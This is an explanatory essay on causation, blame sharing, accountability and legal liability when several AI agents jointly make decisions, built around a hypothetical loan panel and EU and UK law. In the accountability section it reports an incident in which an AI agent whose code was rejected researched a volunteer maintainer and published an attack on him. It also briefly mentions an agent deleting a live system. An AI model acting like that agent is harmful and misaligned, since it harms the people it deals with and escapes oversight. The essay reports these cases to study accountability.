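The bank might object that its voting rule was part of the background. Halpern accepts that causes are relative to a model, and that only the variables an investigator allows to vary can be causes. For example, when a drunk 18-year-old dies in a car crash, a road engineer may look at the sharp bend and a politician at the legal drinking age. Halpern sees this as an advantage, because people who disagree about a cause can argue openly about which model is better. In a commercial dispute, however, each side benefits from a model that leaves out its own choices. The bank would treat the voting rule as fixed, while the three providers would want it considered as a possible cause.

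The options available to agents also affect which of them count as causes. Halpern discusses a case from Wright in which one defendant releases 15 units of effluent and another releases 13, when 14 are enough to cause injury. If the larger polluter could only release everything or nothing, the smaller one is not a cause, since its 13 units never make a difference. If the larger polluter could have released 4 units, the smaller one is a cause. A loan agent that can report a confidence score has more options than one that can only answer yes or no, so it may be a cause where the simpler agent would not be.

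### Dividing the outcome into shares

If the companies want to split a loss, they need numbers that add up. A common choice is the Shapley value, from the theory of cooperative games. Each contributor starts with a default action. The investigator then switches the contributors to their actual actions one at a time and notes whose switch changes the outcome. A contributor's share is its average effect over all possible orders:

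φᵢ = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)]

The sum covers every group *S* that excludes contributor *i*, and *n* is the number of contributors. For the loan, *v*(*S*) is the outcome when the members of *S* act as they really did and everyone else follows the default. It is 1 if the bank grants the loan and 0 if the bank refuses.

If each agent's default is "no" on both conditions, the bank grants the loan only once all three agents have switched to their actual answers, so the last to switch always gets the credit. Each agent is last in two of the six possible orders, so its share is 1/3. If the aggregation rule counts as a fourth contributor, with a vote on the conclusion as its default, all four switches are necessary and each share is 1/4.

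Other reasonable choices give very different results:

| Agents' default | Contributors | A | B | C | Choice of rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Three agents | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | – |
| No | Three agents and the rule | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| No | Six separate answers | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | – |
| Yes | Three agents | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Yes | Three agents and the rule | 0 | −1/6 | −1/6 | 1/3 |

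In the third row, each agent's answers on income and collateral count separately. The loan needed four of the six answers, and two of those came from A. In the last row, the negative shares mean that B and C made the loan less likely, but the rule the bank chose allowed it despite their objections. These shares probably fit most people's view of the case better than equal shares do.

The formula can't determine which default is right. "No" makes sense if a lender should refuse until someone proves that the conditions hold, but it works badly for a wrongful refusal. If the bank had refused the loan by counting votes on the conclusion, a default of "no" would give every agent a share of zero, because three agents that reject everything would also refuse the loan. Halpern suggests that law and contracts can help, since they establish what counts as normal conduct. The bank's contracts could,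 for example, require an agent to answer "no" when it cannot verify a document.

### Blame among cooperating agents

Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, studied agents that make a series of decisions together. They compared the agents' joint performance with the best the agents could have achieved, and looked for a fair way to divide the shortfall. They considered four properties that such a method might have:

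- The blame adds up to the whole shortfall.
- Agents that contribute equally to the shortfall receive equal blame.
- An agent that contributes nothing receives no blame.
- An agent never receives more blame for behaving in a way that improves the joint result.

They proved that no method can have all four. The Shapley value has the first three but not the fourth, so it can penalise an agent for improving. They demonstrated this in a simulation where two agents steered one figure around a grid. One agent could override the other at a cost, based on a forecast of the other's moves. Its blame under the Shapley value was not at its lowest when the forecast was accurate. If the bank divided penalties this way, a provider could have a reason not to improve its agent.

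Another simulation, with four agents, tested a method that blames each agent for everything it could have fixed alone. The method assigned four times the shortfall when any one agent could have fixed the problem, but it assigned no blame when at least two had to change, just as the but-for test fails for the unanimous panel. The Shapley value distributed the full shortfall in both cases. Triantafyllou and colleagues proposed an alternative that never assigns too much blame and satisfies a weaker form of the fourth property, but it leaves part of the shortfall unassigned.

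Investigators often have to estimate the agents' behaviour from incomplete data. In the experiments, Shapley blame calculated from a single estimate was typically too high, and the error grew with the uncertainty. The researchers therefore also tested a cautious version that gives each agent the lowest blame consistent with the evidence. They named it after the jurist William Blackstone, who thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer. Under this version, however, a provider could reduce its agent's blame by keeping poor logs, unless the contract penalises missing records.

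The 2021 study deals with average performance, but a dispute usually concerns one event. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2022) extends Halpern and Pearl's approach to specific events in a sequence of decisions where each agent sees only part of the situation. This setting is closer to the loan panel, since B did not know what A had answered.

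### Automated failure attribution

All these calculations require working out what would have happened if the agents had answered differently. This is simple arithmetic for a vote, but much harder when agents exchange free text over a hundred steps, so researchers have tried using language models to find the fault.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces Who&When, a dataset of 184 failed attempts by 127 multi-agent systems to answer practical research questions. An algorithm designed 126 of the systems, and people designed the other, Magentic-One. Three experts labelled the agent and the step responsible for each failure. They spent 84 hours in total and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their initial labels.

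The experts looked for a "decisive error", meaning a mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. This is a but-for test, with the assumption that later steps would also have gone correctly. If there were several decisive errors, the earliest counted as the cause. This rule can be arbitrary in the loan case. If the collateral was a forgery, A and C both made a decisive error by accepting it, but only A counts as the cause under the rule because it answered 13 seconds sooner.

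Zhang and colleagues then asked GPT-4o to find the labelled agent and step. It named the correct agent most often when shown the whole log at once, in 53.5% of cases, compared with about 21% for random guessing. Showing it the log one step at a time worked best for finding the step, but it was right in only 14.2% of cases, compared with about 12% for random guessing. In the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, its accuracy for steps was close to zero. The reasoning models OpenAI o1 and DeepSeek R1 did not do consistently better.

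These models are now old, and methods have improved. *Abduct, Act, Predict* (West et al., 2025) reported that prompting a model to simulate what would follow from a correction raised step-level accuracy to 47% on the algorithm-designed systems and 29% on Magentic-One. Some newer methods, including those in *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) and *DeFA* (2026), reconstruct how steps depend on one another. A trace that records these links would leave such tools less to infer.

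Research in 2026 has also produced better tests. *ReCast* (2026) describes Who&When Pro, a collection of 12,326 failures from 15 agent frameworks. Each failure was produced by inserting an error into a successful run, and was kept only if the run then failed. The cause of each failure is therefore known, rather than judged by an expert afterwards. However, inserted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones. *BLADE* (2026) had to remove background data that revealed where the errors were. It also withheld the correct answers to the tasks, which is more realistic for a dispute in which the companies disagree about what the right decision was.

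A failure may not always have a single correct attribution. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) presents 289 failures that experts labelled from several perspectives, to allow for more than one defensible answer. Even when there is only one, *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that a tool can name the right agent but the wrong step, since an agent may act many times in one log. Naming the right agent is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, and a provider accused on that basis could reasonably ask what its agent did wrong.

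### Failures without a guilty agent

The Who&When task is also limited because every answer must be an agent and a step. The bank's head of lending chose the aggregation rule months before the loan, so the rule could never be the answer, even though it was a but-for cause.

Cemri and colleagues classified failures by type in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025). According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), their taxonomy organises 1,642 traces from seven frameworks into 14 types of failure in three categories:

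| Category | Typical failures | Possible example in the loan system |
|---|---|---|
| System design | An agent violates its task or role specification, or has no clear point at which to stop | C excludes overtime although the bank's instructions include it |
| Misalignment between agents | An agent withholds information or ignores another agent's input | B learns of the registry mismatch but leaves it out of its answer |
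| Task verification | Nobody checks the result, or the check is wrong | The bank pays out without resolving B's objection |

Some of these failures are clearly caused by a particular agent, but others come from how people organised the system. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes Cemri and colleagues' conclusion that better models will not be enough, because even capable individuals can fail in a badly structured organisation.

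The taxonomy is less complete for agents that belong to different companies. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) notes that the taxonomy came from systems with a shared orchestrator and workspace. Some of its failures, such as losing the conversation history, do not arise when each agent keeps its own context, and other failures arise only when agents have separate principals or private information. The same action can be loyal to one principal and a failure for another. For example, B's provider might want to avoid claims and instruct B to reject every doubtful deed, while the bank wants B's honest best estimate.

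### Using the results in a dispute

Suppose the bank and its providers agreed that whichever company an attribution tool named would pay for a bad decision. At 53.5% accuracy, the tool would name the wrong agent in about 93 of 200 disputes. That figure is an average over a particular set of research tasks, so it is a poor guide to the probability that B caused a particular loss. In many civil cases, a claimant has to show that something is more likely than not, and a tool that is right just over half the time on those tasks doesn't establish that. A matching result from a second tool may not help much, because language models often make the same mistakes.

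Such tools are better at finding patterns across many failures. When Zhang and colleagues added up the results for Magentic-One, all three of their methods correctly identified the agent most often at fault. A bank could use such results to decide which agent to investigate first, without using them to decide who pays for a loss.

For a single decision, the bank can recalculate the vote exactly and then test the disputed parts by rerunning the agents. Suppose the deed was forged and A accepted it without seeing the registry mismatch that agent D had found for B. A's provider could run A 20 times on the original file and 20 times with D's finding included. If A accepted the deed in 19 of the original runs but only 3 of the others, the bank's failure to share the finding was probably a cause of the loan. The provider can do this only if it still has the version of A that made the decision,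 so the bank's contracts should require providers to keep old versions for as long as a borrower or the bank could bring a claim.

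## Accountability when no single agent decides

Suppose the deed was forged, and tests show that agent A accepted it because the bank never passed on agent D's finding. The bank then knows what caused the bad loan, but not who is accountable for it. Agent A cannot appear before a regulator, and its developers never saw the application.

### An actor and a forum

Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct to the forum, which can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. The actor can be a person or an organisation, and the forum can be a manager, a court, an auditor or a parliament. Consequences range from fines to bad publicity, and they need not come from the forum. An ombudsman, for example, can expose a failure and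 leave parliament to act on it.

If the bank publishes a report on its loan panel but nobody can question the bank about it, the bank is transparent but not accountable. A power to switch off an agent is not accountability either, because it can be used without anyone having to explain anything. *Two Concepts of Accountability* also distinguishes accountability as a virtue from accountability as a mechanism. A company that calls itself accountable may mean only that it behaves well. The principle for joint decisions requires the mechanism, with a forum that can call the company to account whether or not it behaves well.

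Accountability differs from three related notions:

| Notion | Question | The forged deed |
|---|---|---|
| Causation | Who or what brought the loan about? | Agent A's answer, the voting rule and the bank's failure to share D's finding |
| Moral blame | Who did wrong, and knew or should have known it? | Possibly nobody at A's provider, which never received the finding |
| Liability | Who must pay compensation or a penalty? | Depends on the law and the bank's contracts |
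| Accountability | Who must explain the loan, to whom, and with what possible consequences? | The bank, to its regulator |

### Assigning accountability in advance

People can assign accountability for a decision if they can identify someone with the information and power to answer for the result. Naming a person who lacks either is not enough. The bank's head of lending can change the voting rule and read the three agents' answers, but she cannot answer for the title search unless the contracts give her access to D's records. It is better to identify the accountable person before the agents act, because after a bad decision everyone involved has a reason to blame someone else.

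After an incident at Matplotlib, a code library, no forum could question the person responsible for an AI agent. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who maintains the library, had rejected code from the agent, which then researched him and published a post attacking him. The person responsible later contacted him anonymously and said the agent had acted on its own with little oversight.

The bioethicist Adam Schiavi describes the case in Undark's *Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem* (2026) and proposes that every agent should have a "human-of-record", a publicly named person who authorises what the agent may do and remains answerable even if it exceeds those limits. This person could stop the agent at any time, and each of its actions would be traceable to them. The proposal would have helped Shambaugh, but it isn't enough for the loan panel, where each agent could have a human-of-record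 while nobody answered for the voting rule that combined their outputs. The bank would also need to name someone answerable for that rule.

### The argument for a responsibility gap

Some philosophers doubt that anyone can fairly answer for such outcomes. Applied to a joint decision, their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if they had some control over it and could foresee it.
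2. No person controlled or could foresee the joint outcome.
3. Therefore, no person is responsible for it.

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson described a human version of this difficulty. He argued that so many officials contribute to a government decision that it is hard to ascribe moral responsibility to any of them, and he called this the problem of many hands.

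Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that the manufacturer or operator of a machine that learns cannot, even in principle, predict what it will do, so it is wrong to hold them morally responsible or liable. In his view, society must either give up these machines, which he considered unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot bridge. This gap can arise even when a machine has only one owner, so it is distinct from the problem of many hands, which can obscure responsibility even when every contributor is predictable. A panel of agents from several companies can have both problems.

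In *Responsibility Voids* (2011), the philosophers Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees studied committee outcomes for which no member is individually responsible. These voids can arise for causal, normative or epistemic reasons. In the loan case, a void could arise because no provider's agent made a difference, because every company did what its contract required, or because nobody knew enough. In later work they also considered fragmentation, where different people are responsible for different features of an outcome. Fragmentation describes the forged deed well, since A's provider might be responsible for how its agent checks documents and the bank for withholding D's finding, but neither for everything that went wrong.

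Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) distinguish gaps in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility (the duty to prevent future harm). Someone can fill one of these gaps without filling the others. Matthias's argument is strongest for culpability. Even if nobody deserves blame for the loan, the bank can still explain the decision to the regulator and change the voting rule.

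### Choosing to combine the agents

One reply to the argument is that people have more control than it suggests. In *The accountability vacuum*, Medsker and Virmani (2026) accept that no single actor controls every step, and that agents can act faster than people can intervene. But they object to treating a system's "autonomous behaviour" as a full explanation of a failure. If an agent deletes a company's live system, people defined its permissions, designed its training and authorised its deployment.

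These choices don't prove that anyone foresaw the result. But Thompson (2017) argues in *Designing Responsibility* that executives can be responsible for an act they didn't foresee if they should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely. Although the bank could not have predicted this forgery, it could have used the agents' error rates to estimate, before adopting the voting rule, how often the panel would accept a forged deed.

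Thompson also rejects the excuse that someone else would have done the same. If it excused one person, it would excuse everyone, and nobody would be responsible. A provider whose agent accepts a forged deed therefore cannot escape responsibility by pointing out that the other two agents accepted it too.

He concedes that after an oil spill or a financial crisis, the harm can exceed everything that investigators can fairly attribute to individuals. He proposes appointing overseers who monitor how an organisation works and recommend or make changes. If they neglect this duty, people will know whom to blame for the next failure, even if many others contributed to it. Overseers need to be both independent and well informed, but these requirements can conflict because the best information often comes from friends inside the organisation.

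A person can be held accountable because of their role, even if they are not personally at fault. A minister, for example, answers to parliament for mistakes by civil servants the minister has never met. Bovens calls this the hierarchical strategy and describes three others. A forum can hold the organisation itself to account, pick any member to answer for the whole, or judge each person by their own contribution. He considers individual judgment the fairest for sanctions, and warns that holding any member to account ignores important differences in guilt. Role-based accountability is fairer if the role carries only a duty to explain and put things right, and punishment still requires personal fault.

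Bovens was writing about public organisations, which have a single head and a boundary. The four companies behind the loan have no common chief executive. However, the bank chose to use the agents, set the voting rule and signed the contract with the applicant, so it can answer for the whole decision, and the three providers can answer to the bank. D's company would answer to B's provider. The gap argument about accountability therefore fails for this loan, although perhaps nobody deserves blame.

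### Owners who never dealt with one another

The replies are weaker when nobody combined the agents. Suppose agents for forty lenders deal with brokers' agents every day, and a convention emerges among them that overtime pay doesn't count as income. No lender chose this standard, and the lenders have no contracts with one another. All forty then refuse a nurse who earns a third of her income from overtime.

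Each lender decided to deploy its agent and can answer for its own refusal. Thompson recommends describing outcomes specifically because a precise description often leads to a responsible person when a general one doesn't. But no lender can answer for the agents' shared convention of ignoring overtime. A lender that corrected its agent could give the nurse a loan, but the other lenders' agents would continue to follow the convention. Each lender sees only its own cases, so it may not know that the convention exists.

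Foresight is less of an obstacle to accountability than it used to be, because after the naming-game experiments a lender can hardly claim that an unplanned convention among agents was unimaginable. Control is the harder problem. If the agents meet on a platform, its operator can watch for such patterns and be held accountable for failing to act. Without a platform, a financial regulator could appoint a body to compare refusals across lenders. In an open environment with no common authority, a responsibility gap remains because there may be nobody to hold accountable for the convention.

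### The Accountability Horizon

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, a preprint, claim to prove that accountability becomes impossible once agents are autonomous enough. They model people and AI agents as a network in which each can influence others. For every type of outcome, an accountability framework gives each member of the network a share of responsibility. They call a framework legitimate if it meets four conditions:

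- **Attributability:** only members with a causal effect on the outcome receive a share.
- **Foreseeability:** a member's share cannot exceed the probability with which it could predict that type of outcome, given its action and what it knew.
- **Non-vacuity:** at least one share reaches a fixed minimum.
- **Completeness:** the shares add up to 1.

The result concerns feedback loops that contain both people and AI agents. An agent's compound autonomy is its executive autonomy multiplied by its epistemic autonomy, both of which lie between 0 and 1. Executive autonomy is the probability that the agent acts in a way its human supervisor would not approve, and epistemic autonomy measures how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. Let Λ be the lowest compound autonomy of any AI agent in such a loop, and *n* the number of members in the smallest loop.

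Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that nobody in the loop can predict certain outcomes of the loop with a probability above 1 − Λ. By the foreseeability condition, each member's share is at most 1 − Λ, so the shares add up to at most *n*(1 − Λ). Completeness requires a total of 1, which is impossible if

Λ > 1 − 1/*n*

This threshold, the "accountability horizon", is 0.5 for a loop of two members, about 0.67 for three and 0.9 for ten. In the paper's hypothetical trading system, the smallest loop has three members and Λ is 0.621, so the shares of responsibility can total up to 1.137 and the system passes. If Λ rises to 0.7, the maximum total falls to 0.9, and 10% of the responsibility has no owner.

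The proof also assumes that each AI agent's behaviour is a mixture of a human-aligned policy and an autonomous one, that causal influence and the ability to foresee an outcome always go together, and that each loop settles into a single stable state. Systems without mixed loops are exempt, however autonomous their agents are. The loan panel is exempt because information flows from the orchestrator to the agents and back without passing through a person. It would lose the exemption if a loan officer commented on each recommendation and the orchestrator then revised it. With executive autonomy of 0.8 and epistemic autonomy of 0.75, the orchestrator's compound autonomy would be 0.6. The officer and the orchestrator could then each bear at most 40%, leaving at least 20% unassigned.

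A regulator has good reasons to reject the foreseeability condition, which treats foresight as a cap on responsibility, whereas Thompson treats it as a threshold. Suppose two bank employees approve a loan without any AI, and each could foresee a 5% chance of fraud. If the loan is fraudulent, the condition limits their combined responsibility to 10%. The condition would therefore prevent full accountability for rare accidents even in ordinary offices. Tibebu and Shemtaga say that legitimate frameworks always exist below the horizon, but their proof assumes that the members' probabilities add up to at least 1, and here they add up to 0.1.

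The limit of 1 − Λ is also doubtful. It comes from how little a member of the loop knows about an agent's private beliefs, but people can often predict a common outcome without that knowledge. If the officer and the orchestrator together approve 95% of applications, the officer can expect an approval with 95% confidence, well above the supposed limit of 40%.

The attributability condition excludes the people who matter most, such as the head of lending who chose the voting rule and the companies that built the agents. The model treats the design of the loop as fixed, so anyone outside the loop has no causal effect on the outcomes and receives no share of accountability. A regulator can instead count their decisions as causes. Tibebu and Shemtaga acknowledge that the impossibility disappears if it is enough for the group as a whole to have caused the outcome.

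Completeness is also questionable. Tibebu and Shemtaga cite Bovens to support it, but he defines accountability as a duty to answer to a forum, and two actors can each owe a full explanation of the same decision. If responsibility only has to add up to γ, the threshold rises to 1 − γ/*n*. For a loop of three, requiring only half of the responsibility to have an owner raises the threshold from 0.67 to 0.83.

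Passing the test may not achieve much either, because the framework allows software to hold shares of responsibility. In a clinical example, the smallest loop contains one physician and two AI agents. If all three could predict an outcome equally well, the software would hold two-thirds of the responsibility. Adding people can also make a system pass without giving anyone more control. If a clerk relayed the loan officer's comments to the orchestrator, the loop would have three members and the maximum total would rise from 0.8 to 1.2, which would put the system below the horizon.

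Tibebu and Shemtaga say that transparency and audits cannot solve the problem at a given level of autonomy. This follows largely from their definitions, which count information that helps a supervisor understand an agent's beliefs as reducing the agent's autonomy. In practice, such information could bring a system back below the horizon. They tested the theorem on 3,000 randomly generated networks but acknowledge that this checks only the model's internal consistency. The paper gives regulators a reason to look closely at loops in which people and agents adapt to each other, but it does not show that accountability is impossible in them.

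### Agents that answer to other agents

Agents could do some of the questioning themselves. Cranefield and Oren (2026), in *Designing for Accountable Agents*, propose agents that can give accounts of their own conduct and demand them from others. The process starts when an agent or person notices a failure or poor performance. The responsible agent explains what it did, the other party questions it, and a judgment follows, possibly with a remedy such as correcting the error, sanctions, compensation or measures to prevent a repetition.

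In the loan system, the orchestrator could ask agent B why it rejected the collateral, receive D's finding, and ask A and C whether they had checked the registry number. If they had not, it could hold the payment and require a registry search for every future application. This would happen within seconds, before the bank lost any money.

Cranefield and Oren illustrate the idea with a fictional earthquake. A robot delivers supplies hours late after meeting an obstacle that was not on its map. A human operator questions the robot and learns that a rule barred it from requesting a new map until the existing one was at least a day old. The operator shortens the limit to an hour and postpones maintenance on the drones so that they can map more often. Days later several drones break down, and a supervisor finds that the operator had not consulted a maintenance technician.

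People still hold the most important roles here. The operator sets priorities, judges the robots' accounts and chooses the remedies, and a supervisor holds the operator to account for a bad remedy. Agents can collect explanations and test them against one another, but a person has to decide what counts as acceptable performance and who bears the loss when they fail. An orchestrator can withdraw an agent's permissions, but the agent has no money to compensate an applicant.

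The proposal is a research agenda and includes no experiment. Its open questions include which records an agent should keep, how detailed an account must be, and when an inquiry is worthwhile. Cranefield and Oren also worry about bureaucracy, because each inquiry may add another check for every agent, including those that never made the mistake. In the loan system, an orchestrator built on the same model as agent A may accept A's bad explanation for the same reason that A gave it. Accountability between agents therefore works best as an early check within a system for which a person or company is accountable.

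### Britain's Senior Managers regime

British law already requires banks to decide in advance who will answer for what. A parliamentary commission reported in 2013 that senior bankers had avoided personal accountability for the failures behind the financial crisis, often by pointing to collective decisions. The Senior Managers regime was introduced in response and has applied to banks since March 2016. Regulators approve senior managers before they start work. Each manager has a written statement of responsibilities, and the bank keeps a map showing how those responsibilities fit together.

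If a bank breaks a rule, regulators can penalise the manager responsible for that area, but only if the manager failed to take the steps a person in that position could reasonably have taken. Managers must therefore answer for whatever their role covers, but are punished only when they are personally at fault. Parliament originally intended managers to prove that they had taken reasonable steps, but in 2016 it placed the burden of proof on the regulators.

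The case closest to a multi-agent system involved an outside supplier. In April 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new computer platform, and many customers lost online access to their money. The platform came from a sister company that relied on many subcontractors. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to ensure that the bank managed the supplier properly. The regulator did not have to prove that he had caused any particular fault in the software.

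By the same reasoning, a senior manager at a British bank could answer for a loan panel without having seen any of the applications. Reasonable steps might include testing the agents together, recording who chose the voting rule and securing access to the providers' records. The regime would cover a manager at agent B's provider only if that company was also a regulated firm. In the case of the forty lenders, forty people would each answer for their own agent, but nobody would answer for the convention.

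When the Prudential Regulation Authority evaluated the regime in 2020, a large majority of the firms it surveyed said the regime had improved behaviour, and senior managers said their responsibilities had become clearer. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because firms were assessing themselves for their own supervisor and there was no comparison group of banks outside the regime. It supports the claim that named roles clarify who must answer, but does not show that they prevent failures. Regulators have fined few people under the regime. Firms have also complained about paperwork and slow approvals, and in 2025 the government proposed to reduce the burden.

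### Blame on the nearest human

Naming a person can make matters worse if a company chooses the wrong one. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that the nearest human operator of an automated system can similarly absorb the blame, protecting the technology and the company behind it, even if the operator had little control. One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009. The autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots had to fly by hand in conditions for which automation had left them little practice.

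The first pedestrian death involving a self-driving test car, in Arizona in 2018, partly fits her description. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, who had been streaming a television programme on her phone, but not Uber, which operated the car. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Federal investigators blamed her inattention, but also criticised Uber's safety culture and its supervision of drivers. Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own software was driving. The driver was at fault, but a forum that judged only her conduct would have missed much of what went wrong.

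Medsker and Virmani see a similar risk for the workers who correct AI systems behind the scenes. When a company markets a system as autonomous, it hides their work while leaving them exposed to liability.

The bank could create a crumple zone by having a loan officer approve 400 panel decisions in an eight-hour day, or one every 72 seconds. If her screen shows only that the collateral passed by two votes to one, she cannot know that the registry number did not match. The regulator would have her name on the decision, but she would have had neither the information nor the time to answer for it. The regulator should question the manager who set her workload and decided what appears on her screen.

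## How the law assigns liability among several companies

Compensation for people who lose money depends on liability, not on whether a manager is held to account, and each company behind a group of agents may argue that another should pay. Liability is harder to assign when an agent picks its own partners than in the loan case, where the bank chose its three providers and signed contracts with them.

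Suppose a homeowner asks company X's assistant to insure her house from 6 May. X built the orchestrator and offers it to the public, so it is both provider and deployer. During the task, the orchestrator picks company Y's broker agent from an online directory, and Y's agent calls company Z's agent to set up the policy. X's orchestrator writes the start date as 06/05/2026. Y's agent passes this on unchanged, and Z's agent, which reads the month first, starts the cover on 5 June. The confirmation also shows 06/05/2026, so she doesn't notice the mistake. On 20 May a pipe bursts and causes €90,000 of damage that no insurer will pay for.

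Both date formats are common, and nobody at X had heard of Z. The loss would not have happened if any one of the three agents had made the format clear, so each agent's conduct is a but-for cause.

### Who pays under each rule

Fault liability, strict liability and a presumption against one company are rules for deciding whether a company is liable. Joint and several liability and proportional shares are rules for deciding how much the customer can collect from each liable company. A legal system therefore has to combine both kinds of rule. The table assumes that a court would hold X 50% responsible, Y 20% and Z 30%.

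| Rule | What the customer must prove | Who pays the €90,000 | If Z is insolvent or unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault liability | A company was careless and this caused her loss | The companies she proves careless | She gets nothing if Z is the only one she could prove careless |
| Strict liability of the deployer | X's service caused her loss | X, which may try to recover money from Y and Z | X still pays in full |
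| Joint and several liability | Each company she sues is liable for the loss | Any liable company, up to the full amount | X or Y covers Z's share |
| Proportional shares | Each company is liable, and for how much | X €45,000, Y €18,000, Z €27,000 | She loses €27,000 |
| Rebuttable presumption against the orchestrator's developer | X's orchestrator ran the task that led to her loss | X, unless it proves that it was not responsible | X pays unless it rebuts the presumption |

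Under fault liability, a company's incentive to be careful depends on whether customers can prove carelessness. Suppose this mix-up happens once in 100,000 tasks, for an expected loss of €0.90 per task. A check that prevents it for €0.30 per task is worthwhile. But if only one customer in five could prove that X was careless, X would expect to pay only €0.18 per task and would save money by skipping the check. Y and Z have the same incentive, and all three may benefit from keeping poor records.

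Strict liability removes this problem for X, which would bear the full €0.90 and so have reason to check dates, test outside agents and buy insurance. Y and Z would have less reason to be careful unless X could recover money from them or stop using their agents. X might also limit its orchestrator to a few large suppliers, which would shut out newcomers.

Joint and several liability encourages companies to choose partners that they can identify and that can pay. If X pays the customer €90,000, it can claim €18,000 from Y and €27,000 from Z. If Z is insolvent, X may have to bear €72,000. Some legal systems would instead divide Z's share between the other two, leaving X with about €64,300 and Y with about €25,700. The customer could also demand the whole amount from Y, so joint and several liability can be harsh on a wealthy company with a small share of the fault.

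Proportional shares avoid that result but leave the customer with the risk that a company cannot pay its share. They also give companies a reason to pass risky steps to partners with no assets. A company that bears only part of a loss may skip a worthwhile precaution. For example, if the check cost €0.60 per task, X would not buy it because it would save X only €0.45 in expected liability, even though it would prevent €0.90 of harm.

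The effect of a presumption depends on what X must prove to rebut it. If X only has to show that Z's agent misread the date, the customer may be left with a worthless claim against Z. If X must also identify a company that can pay, the customer is much better protected, and X has a strong reason to record every exchange and avoid anonymous agents. Y and Z also have a reason to keep records, because X will try to blame them. This stricter version seems the best of the five for a customer who has dealt only with X, although it could be expensive for a small developer. If a bank had deployed X's orchestrator, the presumption would still apply to X, while strict liability of the deployer would apply to the bank.

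Srinivasan suggests joint and several liability, proportional fault and the rebuttable presumption as options for lawmakers but does not choose between them.

### The EU Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) combines strict liability for defective products with joint and several liability. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The EU corrected this date in May 2026; it was 9 December in the original text.

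The directive expressly counts software as a product, and its definition of a component covers intangible items and anything connected to a product. A manufacturer is liable for a defective component if it connected the component itself or consented to someone else doing so. The directive does not require the manufacturer to have picked the component in advance. X built its orchestrator to connect to other companies' agents, so a court could well hold X liable for a defect in Y's agent. Z's agent is a harder case, because Y's agent made that connection and X could argue that it never consented.

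Srinivasan argues that the component parts doctrine in product liability law assumes fixed parts chosen beforehand, whereas agents choose one another during the task. This is a serious problem for a court that must decide who "assembled" the system, but less so in the EU because of the directive's broad definition. When deciding whether a product is defective, a court must also consider the foreseeable effects of other products used with it, so X could not defend its orchestrator simply by showing that the date was correct in X's own format.

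The bigger obstacle for the customer is that her loss is purely financial, which the directive does not cover. Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death or injury, damage to property, or the loss of data. It excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes and data used for professional purposes. The burst pipe damaged her house, but the agents' mistake only cost her an insurance payment. A bank that lost money on a forged deed could not claim either. The directive would therefore not cover much of the harm that agents might cause in offices, such as bad contracts and missed deadlines.

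Suppose the customer had instead asked X's assistant to turn on her heating before a frost, and the same confusion over dates left the heating off until the pipes froze and burst. The agents would have helped cause the damage to the house, and she could claim the €90,000. She would have to prove a defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but not that anyone was careless.

The directive makes this proof easier. If her claim is plausible, a court can order X to disclose relevant evidence, such as its logs, to the extent necessary and proportionate. If X refuses, the court must presume that its product was defective. The court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and she shows that they are likely. X can rebut any of these presumptions.

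If X, Y and Z are all liable, she can claim the full amount from any of them, even if another is insolvent. X cannot exclude its liability to her by contract. If Z is outside the EU, she can also claim against the company that imported its agent or acts as its authorised representative. Z can avoid liability by proving that the defect came from X's design or instructions. The directive also exempts free and open-source software developed outside a commercial activity, but if Z's agent were such software, X could still be liable for harm the agent caused as a component.

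The customer would have to rely on national law to recover her original, purely financial loss. Her best claim is probably for breach of contract against X, since many legal systems restrict negligence claims for financial loss between parties that have no contract. The European Commission had proposed a separate AI liability directive that would have made fault easier to prove, but it announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

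### The directive in national law

The EU's Product Liability Directive takes effect through national laws, which were due by 9 December 2026. Less than four months before that deadline, a survey of all 27 member states by the law firm Reed Smith, *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve states had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and five, including Spain and Greece, had made no known progress. Germany published its law on 27 October. The Austrian government had still not put a bill before parliament on 4 December, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026), a blog post for small businesses.

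If a member state is late in transposing the directive, an individual generally cannot enforce it against a private company in the meantime. The customer would have to sue under the older national rules, which courts should interpret in line with the directive as far as possible. She might also have a claim against the state for the delay.

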